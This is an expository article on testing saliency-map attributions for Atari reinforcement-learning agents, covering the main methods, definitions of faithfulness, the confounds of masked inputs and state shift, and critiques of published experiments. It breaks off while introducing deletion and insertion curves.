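# Validating feature attributions for sequential agents when masked inputs lead to unfamiliar states

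## What does a feature attribution for an agent claim?

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, meant to measure how much that part mattered to the model's output. When the input is an image, the scores usually form a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. Researchers first developed attribution methods for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an image. They have since applied them to agents, programs that act, observe the result and act again, often for thousands of steps. Developers use the maps to find out why an agent fails, or to check whether it succeeds for reasons that would also apply in other situations.

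There are no known correct values to compare these scores against, so the usual check is to hide the highest-scoring parts of the input and see what changes. Two problems confound this check for an agent. The masked input is unlike anything the agent met in training, and a changed action leads to situations the agent would not otherwise have reached.

### An agent in a racing game

Enduro is a racing game for the Atari 2600, a home console whose games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. The player steers a car along a road and scores by overtaking others. The state of the game is everything that determines what can happen next, such as the position and speed of every car. The agent receives only an observation, which in Atari games is a short stack of screen images. In a common setup, each image is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey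 pixels and the agent receives the last four, because a single image does not show motion. One observation is then a list of 28,224 numbers. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) uses this setup for four games other than Enduro. Papers on Atari agents often write $s$ for both the state and the observation, and the formulas below do the same.

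A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. Enduro offers nine actions. One run of the game produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

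With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps further on counts for about 37% of its face value.

Three quantities describe what an agent can expect. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the advantage,

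$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Enduro to show why the difference matters. On an empty road the value may be high, but steering left or right hardly affects the future, so every advantage is close to zero. When a collision is imminent, the advantages move apart.

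The visitation distribution $d^\pi(s)$ is how often a policy visits each state. In Enduro, a skilled driver spends most of the game at speed on open road, while a driver who crashes often spends much of it slowly rejoining the pack, so their visitation distributions are very different. A classifier has no counterpart to this, because its answer to one test image does not affect which image comes next.

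### How the main methods compute a score

The oldest approach asks how steeply an output rises or falls as a pixel changes. Wang and colleagues built a network with separate internal estimates of value and advantage, $\hat V$ and $\hat A$, and drew one map for each from the gradients, which together form the Jacobian:

$$\left|\nabla_s \hat V(s;\theta)\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\nabla_s \hat A(s, a^*;\theta)\right|.$$

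$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $a^*$ for the action with the highest estimated advantage. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain the gradient as a linear approximation in which $Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b$ near a given frame $s_0$, and each pixel's score is its weight in $w$.

A gradient, or slope, describes only the effect of tiny changes to an input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034. A gradient score there makes the feature look almost irrelevant, even though it produced the whole output. More generally, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that attribution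 often measures local sensitivity rather than the effect of an intervention that a person would care about.

Perturbation methods make a larger change and compare the outputs before and after. In occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, a patch of constant colour slides across the frame. If $s'$ is the frame with the patch in one position, the pixels under the patch receive the score

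$$S = Q(s,a) - Q(s',a).$$

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, replaced the patch with a local blur. They first blur the whole frame $I_t$ to obtain a second frame $B_t$, and then mix the two using a mask $M$, a soft spot centred on one pixel, with values near 1 at its centre and near 0 far away:

$$I'_t = I_t + M \odot (B_t - I_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Far from the spot the frame stays sharp. In Pong, a blur over the ball smears its pixels, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as making the policy less certain of the ball's position. Their agents have a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, leaving earlier ones intact. The score is half the squared change in the network's output:

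$$S_\pi = \tfrac12\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\left(V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t})\right)^2.$$

The saliency score is $\tfrac12\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$, where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred, and $\pi_u$ is the vector of logits, the raw numbers that the softmax function converts into action probabilities. If a blur raises all $n$ logits by the same amount $c$, the score is $\tfrac12 nc^2$, but the probabilities don't change because the softmax cancels a common shift. A bright region on a map of these scores therefore may not affect what the agent does.

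Iyer and colleagues mask whole objects. They locate each object in a frame by template matching, paint over it with the background colour and compute $w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$, where $s_o$ is the frame without the object. The value of $w$ is positive if the object raises the expected return, as a pellet does in Ms. Pac-Man, and negative if the object lowers it.

Attribution scores based on Q-values reflect both how good the situation is and how good the action is within it, and the situation usually contributes more. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best action in a state, against an average state value of about 15. A mask that shifts every Q-value by 1% therefore moves a typical one by about 0.15, nearly four times the gap that decides the action.

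Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to isolate the effect on the chosen action. They illustrate the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap. But removing her from the board lowers the value of every move, so a method that reads Q-values directly marks her as important. SARFA first uses the softmax to convert the Q-values into relative ones. For the chosen action $\hat a$, the result $p$ depends only on the differences between Q-values:

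$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{a \neq \hat a} e^{\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,\hat a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = p(s) - p(s').$$

A change that affects all moves equally leaves $\Delta p$ at zero. Next, the method applies the same conversion to the remaining actions alone, before and after the change, and measures how far these two distributions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity $K$:

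$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

The score is low whenever either ingredient is low.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the methods can disagree. Suppose a car blocks the lane in Enduro, and the Q-values are 10 for steering left, 9 for staying in lane and 9 for steering right, so the agent steers left. Hiding the on-screen score lowers all three values by 3, and the agent still steers left. Hiding the blocking car raises the value of staying in lane to 11 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the agent stays in lane.

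| Method | Score display | Blocking car |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Q-value of the chosen action (occlusion, object masking) | 3 | 0 |
| Half the squared change over all Q-values (blur method on a Q-network) | 13.5 | 2 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.46 |

Only SARFA ranks the car above the score display, although only the car affects the action. Even SARFA lowers the car's score ($K$ is 0.75), because hiding the car changes the relative values of the two actions the agent rejected. Puri and colleagues intend this reduction, which they call relevance, because they think a feature that alters the prospects of other actions should count for less. That is debatable. The car matters to the decision because it makes staying in lane a bad idea, and someone who asks why the agent steered left instead of going straight would want to hear about the car.

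All of these formulas are several years old, but the families they belong to remain in use. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) found 54 works, published up to 2024, that explain single actions by the importance of input features. Of these, 32 use saliency maps: 15 rely on attention, a component inside the network that weights regions of the image, ten on perturbation and seven on gradients. Another 15 works apply general-purpose tools. Thirteen use SHAP, which is based on a credit-sharing rule from game theory called the Shapley value, and three use LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the agent's responses to altered inputs (one work evidently uses both). *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists the same perturbation, gradient and attention families. These are counts of papers and do not show what engineers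 use in practice. Only 55 of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières covers compare their explanations with those of another such method.

### The action, the return and the estimate

A claim that a feature mattered is incomplete unless it says what the feature mattered to. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes behaviour (the action the agent chooses), outcome (what follows from its actions, above all the return) and prediction (an estimate of that outcome, by the agent or by an observer).

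Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction of its destination and the distance to it. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by an equally long route. A different arrow would have produced a different turn, so the direction affected the car's behaviour, but it did not affect the outcome, the length of the journey. The car ignores the distance when choosing a turn, so the distance affects neither behaviour nor outcome, but it would help someone estimate how much driving remains.

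Similarly, in the maps that Wang and colleagues drew for Enduro, the value estimate was sensitive to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score display, while the advantage estimate was sensitive mainly to cars immediately in front. The value map supports only the claim that the estimate of future reward depends on the score display, but a person who looked only at that map might conclude that the agent steers by the display.

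Of the formulas above, $S_\pi$ and SARFA concern behaviour, $S_V$ concerns prediction, and raw differences in Q-values combine the two. None of them concerns the outcome, because none contains a return that the agent actually obtained. An input can affect the return only through the agent's actions, so if hiding it leaves every action unchanged for the whole game, the return stays the same even if the value estimate changes. Hiding an input can also change the actions without changing the return, as the two equal routes show. Finding out whether a feature matters to the return therefore requires letting the agent play on without it.

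### What counts as a faithful attribution

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the agent's output depends on. Sarpong and Commey contrast faithfulness with plausibility, or agreement with what a person would have looked at. The two are easy to confuse. Puri and colleagues, for instance, asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles and scored saliency maps against the marks. Huber and colleagues object that such a comparison measures whether a map matches human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's.

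Beyond this contrast, agreement ends. Sarpong and Commey observe that researchers have put faithfulness into practice in "several inequivalent ways". One is perturbation response: remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls, or keep only those features and measure how much of it survives. Another, functional faithfulness, requires the scores $\phi_i$ to add up to the difference between the output for the real input $x$ and the output for a reference input $x'$:

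$$\sum_i \phi_i \approx f(x) - f(x').$$

They also list a causal sense, which they credit to Jacovi and Goldberg. A related measure, infidelity, treats the attribution as a forecast. It draws random perturbations $I$, compares the change in output that the scores imply with the change that occurs, and averages the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^\top \phi - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

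The result depends on which perturbations one draws, so even this one formula stands for a family of measures.

The road sign example shows that an attribution can satisfy one definition and fail another. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent, A, that always turns right when it can read the direction and otherwise tosses a coin. Hiding the whole sign lowers its probability of turning right from 1 to 0.5. An attribution that gives 0.5 to the distance and nothing to the direction adds up to this drop, so it passes the functional test even though hiding the distance has no effect. Multiplying a correct attribution by ten makes the sum wrong but leaves the ranking intact, so a test that removes features in order of rank can't detect the error.

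Their second agent, B, turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance, and tosses a coin if it can read neither. A and B act identically when they can see the full sign, so watching them at that junction cannot distinguish them. Hiding either item alone doesn't change what B does, so a method that hides one item at a time, such as occlusion, gives both a score of zero. Hiding both makes B toss a coin, which shows that its choice depends on them.

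In reinforcement learning, it is also ambiguous which output to measure. Huber and colleagues measure fidelity by the network's output in individual frames, which tests behaviour or prediction. Cheng and colleagues describe a common procedure that tests outcome by removing the important features and checking whether the agent's performance drops. An attribution can do well on one test and badly on the other even when both measurements are correct.

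### Two confounds

A recorded-state test masks part of each saved frame and reads the network's output, without continuing the game. A masked rollout lets the agent play the game using partly masked frames and measures the agent's return.

Either test can suffer from off-distribution inputs, which are observations unlike those the agent saw in training. Enduro, for example, never shows a grey square over the road. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out that pixel masks are inconsistent with how the game draws its frames, and that the network's function may not be well defined on the result. If the action changes, the agent may have needed what was under the square, or the square itself may have disturbed the network. Greydanus and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, where a grey square adds its own edges and colour and might even make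 a network more confident that it has found an elephant. Atrey, Clary and Jensen's experiments led them to recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, not as explanations.

Painting over an object with the background colour does not always avoid the difficulty. A Ms. Pac-Man screen with one pellet erased looks like a screen on which she has already eaten that pellet. The frame is realistic, but it contains different information rather than less. Erasing Ms. Pac-Man herself creates a frame that would not normally occur in play. The tester wants the network to treat the hidden part as unknown, but as Beechey and colleagues note, an agent can't be expected to treat a placeholder that way unless its training included such placeholders. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model on text with masked words, so a masked word is a familiar input for it. The usual Atari agent has not been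 trained on masked frames.

State shift is the change in which states an agent visits, caused by a change in its earlier actions. Suppose a tester hides the cars ahead throughout a game of Enduro. At some point the agent fails to steer, hits a car and loses speed. It then meets different traffic than it otherwise would have, so it makes every later decision in a different state. The final return reflects the hidden cars, the collision and everything that came after it. One bad decision at a crucial moment can reduce the return more than a hundred altered decisions on an empty road, so the size of the loss is a poor measure of how strongly the agent depended on the feature in any given frame. Classifiers do not have this problem. Atrey and colleagues stress that an agent's actions can interact over long periods, whereas a classifier only maps an image to a label.

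Either confound can occur without the other. A grey square on a saved frame is an off-distribution input, but it causes no state shift because the game does not continue. If the tester instead covers the car with perfectly drawn empty road during play, the frame looks ordinary, but the agent may drive into the car and end up in a different part of the game.

In a masked rollout, unfamiliar inputs can also lead to unfamiliar states. The patch that hides a feature can change the agent's action, and that action can lead to a state the agent rarely or never met in training. The next frame is then unfamiliar because of both the patch and the state. If the agent plays badly from that point, it may lack the information in the hidden feature, be reacting to the patch, or be in a part of the game it never learned to play. Its return alone cannot separate these explanations.

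## What did the Atari experiments find about saliency maps?

Atrey and colleagues presented their critique of saliency maps in 2020 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They surveyed the explanations that other researchers had drawn from the maps, then tested three explanations of this kind by editing the game. They reasoned that a good explanation should predict what happens when the situation changes.

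### Forty-six claims and three tests

The survey started with 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of map: gradient maps, the blur method, object masking and attention weights. Eleven of these papers used a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the papers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also proposed what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims (7%), and for none of the 21 about gradient maps.

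Some of the claims would be hard to test. One is that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when its map shifts from the cars to the mileage board with 13 cars left to overtake. Another is that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious observation could show that the agent had not made this mistake.

The three exceptions show what a test can look like. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route from its training. The agent made its usual moves and did not eat the pellet. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface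 when its oxygen ran low. They ran more games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

The 7% figure is a share of the survey's 46 claims, most of which come from a few papers. Yang and colleagues made 17 of them in one paper, and Greydanus and colleagues made eight. Only two of the eleven papers include a test. Testing was uncommon by either measure, but the sample is small and ends in 2019.

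Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form, so that an experiment can contradict them: a set of concepts $X$ is salient, so the agent has learned a representation $R$, which results in a behaviour $B$.

### Editing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues set out the problem with pixel masks as a causal diagram. In simplified form, one step of play is a chain:

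$$\text{game state} \xrightarrow{\;F\;} \text{pixels} \rightarrow \text{logits} \rightarrow \text{action} \rightarrow \text{next game state}$$

In ordinary play, the game state $s$ alone determines the pixels, and the agent sees $F(s)$, where $F$ is the process by which the game draws its screen. A mask $M$ changes the pixels directly, so the agent sees $M(F(s))$, which the game might not draw from any state. If the experimenter instead changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, the agent sees $F(s')$, a frame drawn by the game itself.

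They divide interventions into three classes according to what changes:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Noise designed to fool a network |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring a symmetrical board |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere new |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention unintentionally alters more than its target. Most saliency methods use distorting interventions, although masking a whole object can fall into either of the other two classes. An intervention's class also depends on the hypothesis being tested. For example, mirroring a Breakout board preserves the concept "tunnel through the wall" but not "gap on the left".

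Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps with semantics-preserving edits, which change the game's state but keep a given concept. They reasoned that if an agent has learned the concept, the saliency on it should stay about the same after the edit. They made the edits in Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games with an adjustable state, and measured an object's saliency as the average over a box around it. They trained their agents for 40 million iterations with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together. They drew gradient, blur and object-masking maps for the same edited states.

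### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle at the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a gap at one side of the wall so that the ball slips through and bounces along the top, destroying many bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues reported that their agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The value network was fairly inactive before the tunnel began. Twenty frames later it responded to the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for another 70 frames.

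Atrey and colleagues first tested the hypothesis that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. They shifted the bricks sideways, mirrored them, and mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. Each change preserved the tunnel, so its saliency should have moved with it. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and the mirrored boards did not produce mirrored maps. The researchers conclude that the saliency depends heavily on location.

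The evidence for this case consists of example frames, with no count of how often the pattern holds. The experiment also did not test the last part of its hypothesis, that the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured saliency on the tunnel but not where the agent sent the ball. The original maps were already weak evidence for aiming. In the frames that Greydanus and colleagues published, the tunnel stood out on the map of the value estimate, while the policy's map centred on the ball and the paddle. The value estimate can depend on a tunnel, as it did on the score display in Enduro, even if the agent does not steer the ball towards one.

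### The displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player walks along the lines of a grid, earning points for each new segment covered and avoiding five enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player. Atrey and colleagues considered two possible reasons. The agent might associate a rising score with reward, or it might have learned something like a lookup table from scores to actions, since the game runs the same way every time.

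They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaged over 50 samples. All four manipulations changed the reward over time, usually because the agent died early, and the two that made the number jump about clearly harmed play. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency, both measured against unaltered play:

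| Displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The text of the study describes the object-masking correlations, which run from 0.041 to 0.274, as statistically insignificant in all cases but one, but its table shows that three of the four are significant and only the one for the fixed score is not. Significance is a poor guide here, because the p-values correspond to 1,000 independent observations, while the data are successive steps of averaged games, and neighbouring steps are very alike. After an early death, the experimenters also held the reward at its last value and set the saliency to zero,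 which can create a correlation by itself. The sizes of the correlations are more informative. Even the largest, 0.286, means that one quantity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

Atrey and colleagues infer from this that the same saliency pattern can accompany different behaviour, which is true but does not count against the maps. A driver who obeys speed limits relies on the sign whether it reads 30 or 60, so a correct attribution marks the sign as important both times, although the car moves at different speeds. Similarly, if an Amidar agent's moves depend on the game score, its saliency map could highlight the score display equally in a good game and a disastrous one. The experiment supports the maps on this point, because they marked the score as important and changing the score changed how the agent played.

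An earlier study co-authored by Atrey and Jensen provides further evidence for the lookup table. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained deep Q-networks, which learn action values, on Amidar and then started the agents on slightly altered boards. In one example, with a single segment already filled in, the agent earned roughly a tenth of its usual reward, although the board was closer to completion than normal. On boards with a few filled segments, the agent mostly stood still. An agent trained on these boards reached 77% of the normal reward, so the boards themselves did not cause the failure. An agent that replays a memorised route has to keep track of where it is on that route, and the score would let it do so because it rises with every new segment.

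The score manipulations can't confirm this explanation because they have the same two confounds as a masked rollout. The agent never saw a score of 3,000 counting down during training, and a single early death can account for most of the lost reward. A more specific test would be to show the agent the score from a different point on its usual route and check whether it makes the move it usually makes there.

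### The distance to enemies

Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. The natural explanation is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies to avoid them. The researchers first compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured the saliency again. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency, with the p-value in brackets. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies are brighter, as the explanation predicts.

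| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, ordinary play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 (0.26) | −0.001 (0.97) | −0.204 (<0.001) | −0.126 (0.01) |
| 2 | −0.298 (0.35) | 0.039 (0.68) | −0.191 (<0.001) | 0.132 (0.16) |
| 3 | 0.119 (<0.001) | −0.022 (0.79) | −0.283 (<0.001) | −0.008 (0.92) |
| 4 | −0.275 (<0.001) | −0.028 (0.75) | −0.320 (<0.001) | 0.003 (0.98) |
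| 5 | 0.047 (0.13) | −0.063 (0.47) | −0.217 (<0.001) | 0.032 (0.71) |

The entry that lists a correlation of −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35 is almost certainly a misprint. With 1,000 frames, a correlation that strong would be highly significant, whereas a p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of −0.0298.

The study also reports regression slopes, which for object masking lie between −0.008 and 0.004 in ordinary play and between −0.033 and 0.013 after the enemies moved. Atrey and colleagues take these small values as a sign of a very weak effect. But unlike a correlation, a slope depends on the units of the saliency score, so it can be tiny even when the relationship is strong.

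Atrey and colleagues write that saliency and distance are clearly uncorrelated, and that the blur and gradient maps give the same result. But the results are more mixed. With object masking, enemy 4 fits the predicted pattern and enemy 3 shows the reverse. With the blur method, all five enemies are modestly but consistently brighter when they are near. The gradient maps show the same tendency, with correlations from −0.055 to −0.145. So people who thought nearby enemies looked brighter in the maps were partly right, at least for some methods.

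Most of the association between enemy distance and saliency disappears when the experimenters move the enemies. Only enemy 1, which has the largest sample, still shows a small effect, and only on the blur map. Amidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable, so in ordinary play an enemy's distance varies together with the time, the player's position and the state of the board, and any of these could affect the saliency. The case for experiments is therefore stronger than Atrey and colleagues make it, because a real correlation in recorded play mostly disappeared when the enemies were moved.

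The intervention also has weaknesses. Judging from the published figures, enemies 2 to 5 had only 110 to 150 measurements each, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.17 to be significant. The test would usually have detected an effect as strong as those in the blur column, but it could have missed a weaker one. In the table of interventions, every value for the gradient maps is zero, even the p-values, and no ordinary regression produces that result. An enemy that appears where it never would under the timetable is also unfamiliar to the agent, even though the game draws it correctly.

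### A wrong map or a wrong reading

A saliency map is wrong if it is not faithful to the network. Even when its scores are accurate, a person can infer from them a concept, strategy or cause that isn't there. Showing that an explanation drawn from a map is false therefore doesn't show that the map is wrong.

The tunnel can illustrate the difference. Let $T_c$ equal 1 if there is a tunnel through column $c$ of the wall and 0 otherwise, and imagine two agents with these value estimates:

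$$V_1(s) = v_0 + 2\max_c T_c, \qquad V_2(s) = v_0 + 2\,T_{\text{left}}.$$

The first agent values a tunnel anywhere, while the second values only a gap in the leftmost column. If the tunnel is on the left, filling it in lowers both agents' value estimates by 2, so their saliency maps are identical and show a bright tunnel. If the experimenter mirrors the board, the tunnel still scores 2 on the first agent's map but scores 0 on the second's. All four maps are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the second agent's first map that the agent recognises tunnels.

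The Breakout results are what one would expect from an agent like the second. Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned policy should respond in the same way to the same concept wherever it appears, but nothing in the training ensures this. An agent that usually digs on one side gets little experience of tunnels on the other. The network's design doesn't ensure it either, because the final layers have separate weights for each part of the image. Similarly, an agent that has memorised a safe route past enemies that move on a fixed timetable has little need to watch them, so an accurate map would not brighten when one moves closer.

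Huber and colleagues raise this objection in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They write that when a hypothesis fails, the cause may be a faulty map or an observer who misinterpreted a sound one, and the experiment cannot show which. They add that people have to inspect the maps by hand to form and check the hypotheses, which takes a lot of work. Huber and colleagues instead compute a score for each method.

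Atrey and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They note that an agent's concepts may be quite different from the game's variables, and they present their experiments as a way to evaluate hypotheses affected by this mismatch. They conclude that saliency maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between semantic concepts and behaviour. That can be true even if every map is accurate about pixels, and it is enough to justify their practical advice, since someone who wrongly infers that an agent understands tunnels is misled whether or not the map is accurate. The distinction matters when deciding what to fix, because one extra test on a mirrored board would have exposed the mistake about tunnels, but a more accurate attribution method would not have prevented it.

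To show that a saliency map is wrong, an experiment would have to compare the map's scores with the network's output. It might find that changing a bright feature in the game doesn't affect the output, or that changing a dark one alters the action. The Breakout and enemy experiments compare maps with other maps, and the score experiment compares maps with reward over a whole game, so none of them makes this direct comparison. The blur method's score is by definition the change in output when one blurs a spot, so it can be wrong only as a guide to what would happen if the game drew a frame with the object missing or somewhere else.

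### Later tests on other agents

Atrey and colleagues studied two games and one training algorithm. They call their choice of agent arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a testing method rather than explain a particular agent. Later results suggest that the choice of agent matters a good deal.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite the 7% figure as a reason to check saliency maps against behaviour. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games, all with the same network design. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the network's output backwards through its layers, giving each pixel a share. They added up the shares for each object over a fixed set of 50 frames.

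In Breakout, the algorithms reached similar attributions early in training and then diverged. The two that learn action values, DQN and QR-DQN, ended with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks. A2C and PPO, which train a policy directly, ended with about 20%. The experimenters then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward over ten games:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}.$$

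$\Delta r$ approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, a near-total loss of reward, but stayed close to 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changes a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four. Maps from three other attribution methods also showed DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on the bricks.

This evidence is more convincing than a masked rollout of a single agent because it compares algorithms. The new colour was equally unfamiliar to all the agents, but performance collapsed only in those with high saliency scores on the bricks. The evidence is not conclusive, because the four algorithms fall into just two groups, and another difference between the groups could explain both the maps and the collapse. Still, Atrey and colleagues tested an A2C agent on Breakout, and bricks seem to matter least to A2C agents, so their experiment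 might have turned out differently with a DQN agent. The importance of the score display in Amidar also does not carry over to Breakout.

Beylier and colleagues also tested saliency maps without changing the game's images much. They built one version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, and another in which both balls earned reward. In each of 100 trials per agent, the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher attribution, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Even for agents that had never been rewarded for the second ball, the maps gave it some attribution. These agents did sometimes play it, so the maps had revealed a real habit that earned no reward.

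In ordinary Pong, a plausible reading of saliency maps turned out to be misleading. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that maps for their agents marked both paddles and the ball, which looks like sensible play. But when they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play, the agents' scores fell to the level of random moves. The game programs the opponent to follow the ball, so their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%, and an agent can use the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball. A screen without an opponent is unfamiliar, which may account for some of the drop in scores. The game is still playable in that form, however, because a different kind of agent, which receives a list of objects and had the opponent removed from that list, could play both versions.

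Delfosse and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt how faithful and how fine-grained such maps are. The doubt about detail is better founded than the doubt about faithfulness. The maps marked the opponent's paddle, which did matter, but they could not show how the agent used it, because a single score per region does not reveal that the agent is using one object as a proxy for another.

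Saliency maps have a better record as a source of suspicions that someone then checks. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a network that seemed to work because it scored more than 3,000 points. Its gradients looked orderly for the advantage estimate but chaotic for the value estimate, which led them to two programming errors: a layer was connected in the wrong place, and the two estimates were merged incorrectly. They judged most of their maps by eye, but in this case the code provided an independent check.

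*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined networks that predict reward rather than choose actions. The researchers drew occlusion maps for these networks and then removed the score from the screen to see how the predictions changed. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes in the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels, without reading the digits. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, so this shortcut does not work. The paper recommends removing the score display whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari games.

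*Understanding RL Vision* describes a check in which the agent still sees ordinary frames from the unmodified game. The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. After analysing which features of the network responded to which hazards, the researchers edited its weights by hand to blind the agent to certain hazards while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. They then checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. This tests the interpretation of the maps directly, because that interpretation predicts a specific kind of failure.

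## Can a score on masked frames rank attribution methods?

Atrey and colleagues had to study saliency maps by eye, form a hypothesis and then build an experiment to test it. A recorded-state test takes much less work. It hides pixels in saved frames in the order a map ranks them and reduces the network's responses to a single number, so researchers can compare many attribution methods on thousands of frames. The test avoids state shift, but it still uses off-distribution inputs because nearly every frame is partly masked.

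### Deletion and insertion curves

The usual scores come from two curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. For a deletion curve, the tester starts with the real frame, masks the pixels that the map ranks highest, records the network's output, masks the next group, and continues until the whole frame is covered. An insertion curve starts with a fully masked frame and uncovers the highest-ranked pixels first. The area under each curve summarises it. With $K$ equal steps and outputs $p_0, \dots, p_K$, the area is

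$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

If a map ranks the pixels well, the output should fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion. A good map therefore has a small deletion area and a large insertion area, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) explains.

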